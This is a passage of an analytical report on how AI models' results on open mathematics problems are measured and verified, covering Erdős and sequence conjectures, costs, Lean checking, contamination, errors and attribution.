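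The subset also seems to be easier than the full list. Opus 4.8 at $50 and Fable 5 at $200 had 35 resolved conjectures in common on the subset, so Opus 4.8 resolved at least 35% of it, compared with 30% of the full list. The newer model and the larger budget together therefore gained at most nine percentage points on the same 100 conjectures. Adding nine points to Opus 4.8's result on the full list gives about 190 conjectures, which is probably a better projection than 216.

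### Extra attempts at the Erdős conjectures

FrontierMath Erdős provides the best public record of repeated attempts on hard problems. GPT-6 Astra resolved two of the 68 conjectures in the benchmark run. Adamczewski and Bloom also gave the model further attempts with larger budgets and some changes to the agent. The table combines all of these attempts with the benchmark run.

| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
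|---|---|---|---|
| 74 | disproved | 6 of 6 | $47, $84, $150, $183, $218, $271 |
| 126 | proved | 4 of 4 | $154, $194, $247, $249 |
| 1 | disproved | 2 of 4 | $405, $1,384 |
| 548 | proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |
| 56 others | unresolved | 0 of 172 | none |

Problem 571 is about the maximum number of edges in a graph with n vertices that does not contain a given bipartite graph. Astra proved that for every rational number α with 1 ≤ α < 2, there is a bipartite graph for which this maximum grows like n^α.

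These results look much more like the uneven list than the even one. Astra is very reliable on two of the conjectures and has little or no success on most of the rest. When it solved a problem more than once, it sometimes found different proofs. After a first look, Adamczewski and Bloom thought that the six disproofs of problem 74 contained three distinct arguments, while the two disproofs of problem 1 were essentially the same.

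The costs also bear on whether to make several short attempts or one long one. Let F(c) be the probability that an attempt succeeds before it has cost c dollars. A team with a total budget of B dollars can afford B/c attempts, so its chance of success is

1 − (1 − F(c))^(B/c).

Suppose the team has $300 for problem 74. Two of the six successes cost less than $100, so F(100) is about one third, and at least one of three $100 attempts would succeed about 70% of the time. All six attempts succeeded within $300, so one $300 attempt looks better. The difference is larger on problem 126, where the cheapest success cost $154 and three $100 attempts might well have all failed. No success on problems 1, 548 or 571 cost less than $300, so any number of retries at the benchmark's own limit might have left them unresolved.

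The data are limited, and a model told it had only $100 might have tried a shorter approach. But they suggest that a hard problem needs some minimum amount of work in a single attempt, and that splitting the budget across too many attempts can bring F(c) close to zero.

### The cost of each solved problem

The benchmark run cost roughly $20,000 at the intended limit, or about $10,000 per resolution. Adamczewski and Bloom report that all the attempts together cost over $220,000 for five resolutions, or more than $44,000 each.

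Even that average understates the cost of the last resolutions. Astra had already disproved problem 1 for $405 during the benchmark run, so the further attempts resolved only two more conjectures, 548 and 571. Because of the mistake about Astra's prices, Epoch AI actually spent about $37,000 on the benchmark run. Subtracting this from the total leaves more than $90,000 for each of the two conjectures.

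The 14 successful attempts in the table cost $4,566 in total, about 2% of all the money spent. The rest went on failed attempts. Counting only the cheapest success on each problem, Astra resolved five important conjectures for $1,586, or $317 each. That figure is useful for estimating the cost of repeating the five proofs, but resolving five conjectures without knowing in advance which ones the model can resolve would probably cost much closer to $220,000.

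### How little three failures prove

Astra made an average of about three attempts at each of the 56 conjectures it never resolved. Three failures are only weak evidence that it cannot resolve a given conjecture.

The usual 95% upper bound on p is the value at which a run of failures this long would still happen 5% of the time. For three failures, this means solving

(1 − p)³ = 0.05,

which gives p = 63%. Three failures are therefore compatible with a model that would succeed more often than not. It takes 29 failures in a row to bring the bound down to 10%, and 299 to bring it down to 1%.

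Taken together, the 172 failures put the average chance of success per attempt on the 56 conjectures below about 1.7%. At that rate, one more attempt at each would be expected to resolve at most about one conjecture. The data cannot show which one it would be, or whether a single conjecture has a fairly high chance of success while the others are hopeless.

The same reasoning applies to the two conjectures with one success in three attempts. That record suggests a p of about 33%, but these conjectures stand out from the rest only because an attempt happened to succeed. If all 58 conjectures had a p of about 1%, 178 attempts would produce about two successes, which is the number observed. Further attempts at problem 548 with the same model could therefore succeed far less often than one time in three.

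These bounds also apply only to one version of one model, run with Epoch AI's budgets and agents. According to Epoch AI's results page for the benchmark, by 29 October people and AI systems had solved 12 of the 63 conjectures that Astra failed to resolve in these attempts.

### What OpenAI's ten results cost

On 1 August 2026, OpenAI announced ten results by an internal version of Astra, including a construction of non-sofic groups (roughly, groups that finite permutations cannot approximate) and new upper bounds on how densely spheres can pack in high dimensions. Accounts of the cost differ by a factor of ten. In a blog post, Willison (2026) put it at less than $2,000 per problem.

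OpenAI's announcement, *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, puts the cost of the "total number of tokens needed to find solutions to these problems" at roughly $2,000. Marginal Revolution's *More math breakthroughs from GPT models* (2026) quotes Noam Brown of OpenAI, who said that all ten combined cost under $2,000, which averages about $200 per problem.

OpenAI calculated that average at GPT-5.6 Sol's prices. GPT-6 Astra's prices later turned out to be about twice as high, so the same tokens would cost around $4,000 at Astra's rates. The average covers only finding the arguments. People then used the model to prepare the manuscripts, and the model wrote each proof in Lean, which can easily cost more than finding the proof.

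More importantly, OpenAI calls the ten results "a selection" and does not say how many other problems the model tried. As Willison pointed out, nobody outside the company knows how much it spent on problems the model failed to solve. If the model had tried 100 problems at $200 each and solved only these ten, each solved problem would have cost $2,000, ten times as much. The real multiple could be larger, since a failed attempt usually runs until someone stops it.

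OpenAI disclosed more about its October release. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that the company gave the model about 4,000 problems and organised the results into 372 groups. By these figures, about 9% of the problems led to a result that OpenAI chose to publish.

### Costs that include the failures

First Proof's costs are easier to interpret because they cover the whole run, including the problems a system got wrong. First Proof reports that in the third batch, GPT-6 Astra without a scaffold cost $36 for all ten problems, while the ProofCouncil scaffold cost $1,888. The open-weight entrant cost about $2,000 and solved nothing, so it has no cost per solved problem.

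| Run | Problems solved | Cost per success, successful attempts only | Cost per solved problem, with failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence conjectures, Claude Opus 4.8, $50 cap | 147 of 492 | $10 | about $127 |
| Erdős conjectures, GPT-6 Astra, benchmark run | 2 of 68 | $233 | about $10,000 |
| Erdős conjectures, GPT-6 Astra, all attempts | 5 of 68 | $326 | over $44,000 |
| OpenAI's ten results of August 2026 | 10 of an unknown number | about $200 | unknown |
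| First Proof, third batch, GPT-6 Astra alone | 7 of 10 | not reported | $5 |
| First Proof, third batch, ProofCouncil | 9 of 10 | not reported | $210 |

The last column ranges from $5 to more than $44,000, and much of that spread comes from differences in the problems and the required form of the answer. First Proof's questions all have fairly short human proofs, and the systems could answer in prose. Mathematicians had failed to resolve the Erdős conjectures for decades, and the model had to write its proofs in Lean. The two First Proof figures also exclude the cost of refereeing.

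In First Proof, ProofCouncil cost $1,852 more than plain Astra and solved two more of the ten problems, or $926 per additional problem. The solve rate rose by 20 percentage points for about 52 times the spending, a modest gain of nearly 12 points per tenfold increase. This is close to the slope for the sequence conjectures, but with only ten problems the match could easily be a coincidence, and ProofCouncil does more than run for longer. Based on this result, First Proof warns that access to computing power may become a barrier to basic research in mathematics.

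### Giving two systems the same budget

It is hard to give two systems equal budgets, because what a dollar limit buys depends on prices, which companies can change at any time. If a company halved a model's price, $200 would buy twice as many tokens, and on the trend Adamczewski found, the unchanged model would score about three points higher.

Token limits can also skew a comparison, because models differ in how much they do with each token. Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent tester of AI models, found that GPT-6 Astra used a third as many tokens per coding task as GPT-5.6 Sol at the highest effort setting, but cost about 15% more per task. Astra could therefore do about three times as many of these tasks as Sol under the same token limit, but slightly fewer under the same dollar limit. The ratio may be different in mathematics, but the choice of unit could change which model comes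 out ahead. If testers publish token counts, prices and the date, others can recalculate the result later.

Models may also behave differently depending on their budget. The agents in Adamczewski's test could look up how much money remained, and an agent with a $200 limit may spend the first $50 exploring. The score at the $50 point of a $200 run would then underestimate what the model could do with a $50 limit. Running the model separately at each limit avoids this, but costs more than taking all the results from a single run.

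The formula for pass@k also assumes that attempts share nothing. Many scaffolds deliberately break this assumption. The provers in AlphaProof Nexus use a common record of proved subgoals, and the agents in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes run exchanged ideas. Such a run is a single attempt with a large budget, and a fair comparison would count all the resources the agents used. Sharing between successive attempts is easier to miss. If a second attempt starts from the notes or lemmas of the first, it may use few resources itself because the first attempt did most of the work.

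When attempts are separate, a team with a reliable checker can save money by making them one at a time and stopping at the first success. If each attempt has a p = 10% chance of success and the limit is ten attempts, the team would make 6.5 attempts on average. Counting all ten would overstate its costs, and counting only the successful attempt would badly understate them.

In its announcement of the Erdős benchmark, Epoch AI suggests that future work could measure how the number of solutions grows with the budget per attempt and the number of attempts. Doing this thoroughly would be expensive. Even at $300 per attempt, 29 attempts at each of the 68 conjectures could cost up to about $590,000 for a single model. That many attempts would put the upper bound on p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, at about 10% for any conjecture where all of them failed.

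## How often is a reported solution wrong, already known or not what was asked?

Solve rates and costs per solved problem depend on how many of the reported solutions are real. A candidate solution may have a wrong proof, answer an easier question than the one intended, or give an answer that someone published years earlier.

When Google DeepMind ran Aletheia on Bloom's list in December 2025, some of the answers were wrong, some were already known and some did not solve the intended problem. A perfect proof checker would have removed only the wrong proofs, leaving 63 correct answers, of which 58 were not new solutions to the intended problems.

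### Answers that were already in print

In 2025 the mathematician Mehtaab Sawhney was trying out ChatGPT for literature searches. When he gave it an Erdős problem, it found a paper with the solution. According to Scientific American, he then contacted Mark Sellke, a mathematician recently on leave from his academic post to work for OpenAI. Together they used ChatGPT to find published solutions to nine more Erdős problems and partial solutions to another 11.

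In October Kevin Weil, then a vice president at OpenAI, wrote on X that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems. Many people thought he meant that the model had solved them. Bloom objected that GPT-5 had only found existing papers that he had missed. Weil deleted the post after a backlash, according to *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem*, eWeek's article on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture that OpenAI announced the following May.

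The searches were still useful. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that Bloom had hoped from the start that modern mathematics would clear up the more obscure problems on his list and leave a core of interesting ones, and finding a forgotten paper serves that purpose as well as a new proof does. By early 2026, according to Scientific American, AI tools had helped move about 100 Erdős problems into the "solved" column since October, mostly by searching the literature. That is about 14% of the roughly 700 problems then open, but as a solve rate it would mostly measure literature search.

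Problem 397 is a harder case because the AI system wrote out a proof of its own. Let B(n) be the number of ways to choose n things from 2n, so that B(1) = 2, B(2) = 6, B(3) = 20 and B(4) = 70. Erdős's question is whether there are only finitely many ways for a product of these numbers to equal another such product, if no n appears twice. One example is

B(2) × B(6) × B(49) = B(3) × B(4) × B(50).

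It belongs to an infinite family. For any whole number a from 2 upwards, let c = 8a² + 8a + 1. Then

B(a) × B(2a + 2) × B(c) = B(a + 1) × B(2a) × B(c + 1).

One can check this with the rule B(n + 1) = B(n) × 2(2n + 1)/(n + 1), which makes nearly everything cancel. So the answer to Erdős's question is no.

GPT-5.2 Pro solved an Erdős problem in January 2026, but people later noticed that it matched a problem from the 2012 tests used to choose China's team for the International Mathematical Olympiad. The proof was correct, but it was no longer evidence that AI could solve a problem mathematicians had failed to solve. The model may have drawn on a solution to the competition problem in its training data or worked out the answer from scratch, and the proof alone isn't enough to tell which. A search for papers about the Erdős problem could easily miss the match, since a competition problem need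 not mention Erdős.

Tao wrote in January that most of the earlier Erdős problems that AI solved in this way later turned out to have solutions in the literature. A result that looks new can turn out to be known when somebody finds an old paper, but the reverse hardly ever happens. Any count of new solutions is therefore likely to shrink for some time after publication, and the most recent entries are the least certain.

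### A question that needed repair

Problem 728 is about factorials (n! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n). If a + b = n, then a! × b! always divides n!, because the quotient is the number of ways to choose a things from n. Erdős asked whether a! × b! can divide n! × (a + b − n)! when a + b exceeds n by more than a constant times log n.

Taken literally, the question has a trivial answer. If b = n, then a + b − n = a, so the two products are equal and one divides the other. In this case a + b exceeds n by a, which can be far larger than log n. Erdős almost certainly didn't mean to include this case, but his wording allows it.

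People on Bloom's site reconstructed a more sensible version, in which a and b must both stay well below n. GPT-5.2 Pro then proved there are infinitely many examples with an excess close to any chosen multiple of log n. Signpost News reports that this took several rounds of prompting, and that Aristotle, a tool from Harmonic, turned the argument into a Lean proof.

Tao called the result a milestone but qualified the claim. He said AI had solved the problem "more or less autonomously" after feedback on a first attempt, and had answered the question in the spirit of the version that the site's community had reconstructed. Nobody had found the same result in the literature, although people had found similar results with similar proofs.

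Whether problem 728 counts as solved therefore depends on how the problem is interpreted. Testers who take the wording literally have to accept the trivial answer, but the alternative is to guess what Erdős intended. The fairest approach is probably to agree on a repaired statement before any system attempts it. Otherwise, the people repairing it may know which version a model can prove and may unintentionally choose that one.

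A misformalization in Lean causes the same kind of failure, and some of the recent conjectures in OpenConjecture were worded so loosely that they had trivial counterexamples. Old questions like Erdős's have the added difficulty that he is no longer alive to clarify them.

### A public record of AI contributions

Tao and other volunteers keep a wiki of AI contributions to the Erdős problems. It has separate categories for solutions that AI produced largely by itself, collaborations with people, literature searches, and Lean versions of existing proofs. For the solutions that AI produced largely by itself, the volunteers also record whether anyone has since found an earlier solution, so an entry can change category long after the proof appeared, as happened to problem 397.

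The total number of Erdős problems AI has helped with depends heavily on which categories are counted. In January 2026, according to Signpost News, Tao counted at least eight cases of meaningful autonomous progress by AI. Scientific American's figure of about 100 came from the same wiki at around the same time, but it also included the literature searches. Both figures accurately describe AI's help with Erdős problems, but only the smaller one is a useful measure of AI's ability to find proofs.

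In the early entries, the problems that AI solved without help tended to have short proofs by standard methods. Harder or more original solutions usually involved more human work. Later results have weakened this pattern, since GPT-6 Astra disproved problem 74 and proved problem 126 with no mathematical help.

The wiki carries a warning that negative results are largely missing. People who get a proof from a model have a good reason to report it, while those who get nonsense usually do not. Eight solutions would look the same on the wiki whether they came from 500 people trying ten problems each or 20 people trying one each, so it can't be used to work out a solve rate. It is still a good record of which problems AI has helped with, and it can correct exaggerated claims about particular ones.

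### 722 manuscripts in one day

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems. The company said it had given its model about 4,000 problems, a figure that most announcements leave out. Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent.

Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI classed 63% of the 372 problems in the release as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. The numbers in the last two rows below follow from those percentages.

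| | Number | Share of problems attempted |
|---|---|---|
| Problems given to the model | about 4,000 | 100% |
| Problems with a published result | 372 | 9% |
| Fully solved | about 234 | 6% |
| Solved in special cases | about 100 | 2.5% |

The solve rate is therefore closer to 6% than to 9% if a solution has to answer the whole question. A proof of a special case doesn't meet that standard, though it can still be valuable. For example, a proof in three dimensions may be a major paper even if the conjecture is about every dimension.

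Even 6% is impressive given how many fields the problems cover and how little was spent on each. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average at roughly three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking per result. Leech and colleagues convert this, very roughly, to $100–$1,000, which is too little to pay for the thousands of cooperating agents that OpenAI had used on the Navier–Stokes equations.

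The three-hour figure covers only the successes. If each failed problem took just as long, the 4,000 problems would have needed about 12,000 hours in total, or roughly 51 hours for each problem fully solved. The real figure could be higher or lower, depending on how long the model ran on the failed problems.

OpenAI published the prompts for only ten of the 372 results, along with summaries of the model's reasoning. For the others, outsiders can read the proof but not the prompt. A prompt may contain only the problem, or it may suggest that the conjecture is false, which removes half of the search. Readers therefore mostly have to trust the company's description of its procedure.

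Some results are far more important than anything in the tests described so far. The most striking concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how evenly the prime numbers are spaced. The zeros that matter lie in a vertical strip where the real part is between 0 and 1. Before October, mathematicians could rule them out only in a thin region at the edge, which narrows higher up the strip. OpenAI's model proved that there are none to the right of 7/8. By symmetry, there are none to the left of 1/8 either, so a quarter of the strip is empty. Leech and colleagues note that this result did not come from OpenAI's standard procedure, so it probably took much more than three hours. The result shows what the model is capable of, but it is a poor guide to what a single prompt can achieve.

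### A sign error and three withdrawals

OpenAI warned that its AI math manuscripts might contain errors before anyone outside the company had read much of them. In *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors*, Chen (2026) reports that the repository's introductory file contains a caution about results without a Lean proof.

The first withdrawals came on 7 October, less than 24 hours after OpenAI released the manuscripts. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript, and two others used a construction that depended on it. OpenAI withdrew all three, and each now has a notice explaining the gap.

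OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts, repairing proofs, correcting statements, clarifying assumptions and replacing an outdated citation. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company would correct errors promptly and withdraw any paper it could not repair, according to *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文，陶哲轩转载“停止与OpenAI合作”倡议* (2026), a report on the Chinese financial news site 金融界. In February, OpenAI had similarly lost confidence in one of its First Proof solutions.

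Mathematicians make sign errors too, and often correct their papers after colleagues read them. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell University, told Retraction Watch that he was not surprised to see one error invalidate three papers and expected people to find more.

Three of the 722 papers, or 0.4%, were withdrawn. None of the three had a Lean proof, so a better comparison is with the roughly 400 papers that had no Lean code, which gives a rate of about 0.8%. All three withdrawals come from a single mistake, so counting them as three errors would overstate how often the model went wrong.

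However, the number of withdrawals means little unless we know how many of the papers have been read carefully. If specialists had carefully read all 400 and found no other fatal errors, the estimated share with fatal errors would be 0.8%. If they had read only 40, including the three withdrawn papers, it would be 7.5%. The count was still three in mid-November, which is mildly reassuring, but five weeks is a short time for reading hundreds of research papers.

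Errors are more damaging when papers depend on one another. OpenAI's paper on Hilbert's tenth problem over the rational numbers gives a 62-page proof that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in fractions. The proof relies on two other new papers in the release. If each of the three papers had an independent 3% chance of a serious error, the chance of at least one error would be nearly 9%, and any error could undo the final result until someone repaired it. A long chain of new papers therefore needs better checking than a single paper does, and Lean is especially useful there.

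### What the Lean files cover

On 10 October, Leech and colleagues reported that 42% of results had a complete Lean proof. A month later, *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog Xena, reported that around 45% of papers had some Lean code. OpenAI had promised to add more formalizations, which may explain some of the difference, but the figures also measure different things.

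Buzzard found that for about 38 (13%) of the 290 theorems with Lean code, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never said that it did. In these cases the code usually proves an intermediate result, and Buzzard's impression is that OpenAI published before some of the formalizations were finished.

One example is Lech's conjecture, an open question from 1960 about multiplicity, a number that measures how complicated a point on a geometric shape is. OpenAI's paper proves it in full generality, but the main theorem in the Lean file is only Corollary 5.4 of the paper. Buzzard considers the Lean proof of that corollary impressive in itself. Human readers still have to check the rest of the argument, which is written in prose.

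For the other 250 or so theorems, Lean verifies the proof, so people only need to confirm that the formal statement matches the one in the paper. Buzzard wrote in November that nobody had yet done this systematically for the whole release, but that he had no reason to expect failures.

The statements are easier to compare when more of the necessary mathematics is already in Mathlib. The theorem about the zeta function takes nine lines and uses Mathlib's definition of the function, so a specialist can check the statement in minutes. People outside OpenAI have also rerun the Lean check. For both reasons, it is one of the best-confirmed results in the release, even though its written proof is 199 pages long.

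The Hodge conjecture, a problem about the shapes that polynomial equations define, is at the other extreme. A proposed Lean statement of it for Google DeepMind's repository relies on more than 10,000 lines of new definitions. A mistake in any of them could change what the statement means, so someone would have to read them all before trusting that a proof answered the right question.

Sometimes a proof is evidence that the definitions are right. The company Axiom has produced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. About 5,600 lines define the groups on the list, and Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have checked all of them carefully. He considers the proof by far the best evidence that the statement is correct. If the definition of one group were wrong, the list would probably be incomplete and the theorem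 false, so no proof would exist.

This reasoning works because most mistakes in a complete list make the theorem false. It is much less reassuring when the most likely mistake in a definition would make the theorem easier to prove. Someone who assesses a Lean proof needs to know the subject well enough to judge which kind of mistake is more likely.

Outsiders also have to be able to run the code. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the 13 million lines were too much for his computer's memory. He told the company that he could not vouch for the proof until he had seen it compile, and Anthropic gave him temporary access to a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. For the largest proofs, the only people with suitable machines may be those with a stake in the result.

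### Who had the idea?

OpenAI's ten results of August 2026 all came with Lean proofs, but they still led to a dispute over attribution. According to OpenAI, people prepared the manuscripts with the model's help. Credit belongs in the manuscript, so checking the Lean proofs more thoroughly could have settled any doubts about the mathematics but not the complaints about attribution.

OpenAI handled the October release differently. It consulted an independent advisory group on mathematics and AI at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, and published rules for revising and citing the papers. It also committed to improving the citations and explanations in future releases. These changes are sensible, but mathematicians who read the papers still have to do much of the work of tracing ideas.

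OpenAI did not follow all of the group's advice. TechSpot reports that the group had asked AI developers to stop testing advanced problems on proprietary models, and that OpenAI replied that it needed such tests to develop tools that would speed up research. Some mathematicians objected to the work altogether. The Association for Human Mathematics complained in a statement, which Tao shared, that nobody had asked for the work, and urged mathematicians to stop cooperating with OpenAI.

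Missing citations are unfair to the people whose work was used, and they can also make AI seem more original than it is. Suppose a model proves a conjecture by combining two lemmas from an obscure thesis. If the manuscript cites the thesis, readers can see that the model found the right source and a way to use it. Otherwise, they may believe that the model produced the lemmas itself and overestimate what it can do on a problem with no such source.

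Experts can also say what the new idea is. The paper on the zeta function describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. The number theorist Frank Calegari called the theorem a very strong intermediate result, and wrote that nobody had imagined proving it without also proving the Riemann hypothesis. Both descriptions can be accurate, because a proof can use mostly familiar methods and still reach a result that specialists had thought was out of reach.

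An idea that people understand is also more likely to lead to further work. Within days of the release, another paper had built on the zeta result, and four other papers in the release cite it. This is good evidence that the theorem is useful. It also helps with checking, because people who build on a theorem have a reason to notice errors. OpenAI plans to pay for workshops and conferences on the major results. But for most of the 372 problems, only a handful of specialists may be able to explain what the model did, and they have other work to do.

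### Published solutions become training data

Every list of open problems becomes more contaminated as people and AI systems publish solutions, and large releases speed this up. In October, OpenAI put answers to hundreds of problems online in a single day, including several from the Erdős benchmark.

Epoch AI proposes dropping from that benchmark every problem solved before a model's training cutoff, which can change the scores a great deal. Suppose an older model has solved four of 60 conjectures and a newer one has solved nine. Suppose also that people had published solutions to 12 of the 60 before the newer model's training cutoff, including all four that the older model solved and five of the nine that the newer one solved. Dropping those 12 leaves the older model with a score of 0 out of 48 and the newer one with 4 out of 48.

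The comparison is now fair in the sense that neither model could have read the answers. But the older model's score no longer counts the problems it really solved, and comparing the newer model's 8% with a score from the original list would show a decline caused by the filter.

Failures are informative even without the correction. Epoch AI points out that a later model is presumably weaker at mathematics if it fails on a problem that an earlier model solved. This inference is sound when each model has had several attempts, but with one attempt each, the earlier model may just have been lucky.

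Filtering by date depends on knowing when a solution first appeared. A filter based on the site's records would have treated problem 397 as unsolved until January 2026, but a matching question had been available since 2012, so every model in the comparison could have seen an answer. Each of the old papers GPT-5 found in October 2025 would have caused the same mistake.

A model whose training cutoff predates a solution can still find that solution if it can search the web during the test. Testers therefore also have to restrict the model's sources, as Epoch AI does for the Erdős conjectures.

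Known methods are harder to filter out than known answers. A new proof often contains a technique that works on neighbouring problems, as mathematicians found with Astra's proof of problem 548. A later model trained on that proof may solve a related conjecture that is still open. No rule about training cutoffs would exclude that conjecture, and perhaps none should, since human mathematicians also learn from each other's papers. But the later model would have had an easier task than the earlier one, even with the same problem list, budget and checker.

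## Why do published solve rates range from zero to over sixty percent?

The table lists some of the best-known solve rates, with the conditions behind each one.

| List | System | Solved | Budget and attempts | Who or what checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Erdős | GPT-6 Astra (four other models solved none) | 2 of 68 (3%) | $300, one attempt | Lean |
| OpenAI's October release | an internal model | 372 of about 4,000 (9%) | mostly one prompt | OpenAI, with complete Lean proofs for 42% of results |
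| OEIS Open | Claude Opus 4.8 | 147 of 492 (30%) | $50, one attempt | Lean |
| OEIS Open, random subset | Claude Fable 5 | 44 of 100 (44%) | $200, one attempt | Lean |
| OpenConjecture sample | three GPT models in turn | 125 of 200 (62.5%) | a few dollars, up to three attempts | nobody before the count |
| First Proof, third batch | GPT-6 Astra | 7 of 10 (70%) | about $4 on average | expert referees |

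### Where the spread comes from

Solve rates depend most on the list of problems. Researchers have run GPT-5.6 Sol on at least five lists. It resolved none of 68 Erdős conjectures, 3% of 236 targets from Formal Conjectures, 6% of HorizonMath's open problems and 43% of 100 integer-sequence conjectures. In *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*, it proposed solutions to 41% of a sample from OpenConjecture.

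The Erdős and integer-sequence tests are the most directly comparable, because both gave the model one attempt and required a proof in Lean. The Erdős test had the larger budget and gave its agent more tools, but GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 solved none of its problems. On the integer-sequence test, they solved 43% and 44%. Almost all of that difference must come from the problems.

Differences in budget explain much less of the range. Under Adamczewski's trend for the sequence conjectures, raising the budget from $50 to $300 would add only about eight percentage points to the solve rate. The two highest rates in the table also come from the two cheapest runs.

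Solve rates depend on whose attempts are counted. GPT-6 Astra resolved 3% of the Erdős conjectures in the benchmark run and 7% when Epoch AI included its extra attempts, while everyone together had resolved 25% by the end of October. The range is even wider for the first ten First Proof problems, from 20% to 80%. According to Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*, the best public models proved two of them in the organisers' tests. OpenAI claimed five with its unreleased model and Google DeepMind claimed six, and together their claims cover eight.

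The effect of changing the verifier can range from negligible to very large. Switching from one strict Lean checker to another lowered Claude Opus 4.8's score on the sequence conjectures from 30% to 29%. On HorizonMath, adding a judge that rejects disguised numerical answers lowered GPT-5.4 Pro's score from 45% to 7%.

Testers also differ on what counts as solved. OpenAI's 9% solve rate falls to about 6% if a solution must answer the whole question. Leech and colleagues contrast the 9% with the 45% in an earlier OpenAI announcement, but a different selection of problems could easily explain that gap.

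### Two hundred conjectures drawn at random

The OpenConjecture figure is the highest in the table for problems with no known solution, and the easiest to misread. Helen Jenne of Pacific Northwest National Laboratory and three colleagues wanted to know what language models do with ordinary conjectures, rather than those that make the news. They started with 3,030 recent conjectures that a language model had labelled open. They removed 769 whose papers did not have mathematics as their main subject category, and a second model reclassified another 337 as not really open. They then drew 200 papers at random from those that still had conjectures, and one conjecture from each.

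Drawing one conjecture per paper stops a paper with a dozen related conjectures from dominating the sample. But a conjecture that is alone in its paper is then more likely to be selected, so the result describes a typical paper more than a typical conjecture.

GPT-5.6 Sol tried all 200 problems first, with the full paper and web search. It had to answer with a proof, a counterexample or "unresolved", and was told that a flawed proof was far worse than an honest "unresolved". GPT-5.6 Sol Pro then tried the remaining problems, and GPT-6 Astra Pro tried those still left after that. These last two models had no web search but could read the earlier attempts.

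| Model | Conjectures attempted | Proofs | Counterexamples | Candidate solutions | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 200 | 33 | 49 | 82 | $0.97 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol Pro | 118 | 11 | 15 | 26 | $0.41 |
| GPT-6 Astra Pro | 92 | 11 | 6 | 17 | $1.71 |

If the average attempt cost about as much as the median one, the whole run cost around $400, or a little over $3 per candidate solution. The real total was probably higher, since a few long attempts can raise an average well above the median. GPT-5.6 Sol's attempts cost more than Sol Pro's because it read much more, with a median input of about 132,000 tokens against 6,000 for Sol Pro. Jenne and colleagues turned web search off after the first pass because some answers read more like literature reviews than attempts at the problem.

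After a model wrote a solution, a fresh copy of the same model reviewed it. These reviewers accepted 84% of the candidate solutions, or about 105, including all 17 from Astra Pro.

Many of the counterexamples were very simple, such as a ring of five points, the trivial group (which has only one element) and a graph with a single point, which the model's answer labelled a "literal counterexample". Some answers also suggested a small change to the conjecture that would rule out the counterexample, and the mathematicians may well have meant that version all along. The reviewing model rated it plausible that the mathematicians had implicitly excluded a significant share of the counterexamples found in the first two passes.

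The reviewing model also graded how new each accepted counterexample was. It labelled about 60% of those from the two Sol models "off-the-shelf", meaning they would be on a specialist's standard list of things to try, and the rest were standard constructions. Five of Astra Pro's six counterexamples needed a less obvious choice. This fits the experiment's design, because Astra Pro was given only the conjectures that two earlier attempts had failed to refute.

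Nine of the proofs were for conjectures that a later paper had already settled, although three of these included an independent argument. Others followed almost immediately from known results. Seven of Astra Pro's 11 proofs built on the earlier models' partial work.

### Why 125 of 200 is not a solve rate

Jenne and colleagues warn that their figures "should not be interpreted as rates of newly solved open problems". No expert checked the solutions, and a model may miss the same mistakes when reviewing a solution as when writing it. Even the correct solutions would include answers to badly worded conjectures and results already published.

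Aletheia's results give a rough idea of how many accepted answers experts might reject. People judged 31.5% of its gradable Erdős answers and 75% of its First Proof solutions correct. If those shares applied to the 105 accepted candidates, between 33 and 79 would be correct, or 17% to 39% of the sample. The GPT models are newer, so the true share could be higher. But these figures cover only correctness, and most of Aletheia's correct Erdős answers did not address the intended question.

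Even a carefully checked rate on this list would be hard to compare with the 3% on Bloom's list, because Bloom's conjectures have mostly stayed open despite decades of work. Mathematicians who state a conjecture in a new paper may not have seriously tried to prove it, or may have expected it to be resolved soon.

Later attempts at the same conjectures raised the share with a candidate solution from 41% to 54% and then to 62.5%, although the models also became stronger. Before the test, a language model had estimated how likely each conjecture was to be solved soon. The estimates averaged 0.34 for the conjectures that the models went on to prove and 0.26 for those left unresolved, with a lot of overlap. Filtering a list of conjectures by such estimates would therefore make it only somewhat easier.

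Failures were also hard to recognise. The unresolved answers contained a median of five to eight lemmas and theorems with proofs, and many looked nearly finished. Neither their length nor the number of proved statements predicted whether the next model would succeed.

### Tao's objections to announced successes

Tao wrote in August that people had not gathered most of the evidence about AI's mathematical ability under controlled conditions. Adamczewski and Bloom divide his complaint into four objections and add a fifth of their own:

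- Companies announce successes but not failures.
- They often leave out the number of attempts and the amount of computation.
- Outsiders can't tell how much mathematicians guided the model.
- It is often unclear how much of a solution was already in the literature.
- Different models rarely attempt the same problems, so nobody knows which is better or when an ability first appeared.

Existing tests answer these objections to different degrees.

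| Test | Failures counted | Cost known | Human guidance ruled out | Protection against known answers | Models compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Erdős | yes | yes | yes | open problems, no internet | yes |
| OEIS Open | yes | yes | yes | open problems, no internet | yes |
| First Proof, second and third batches | yes | yes | yes | unpublished proofs, expert referees | yes |
| OpenConjecture sample | yes | medians only | yes | weak, since some answers were in print | no |
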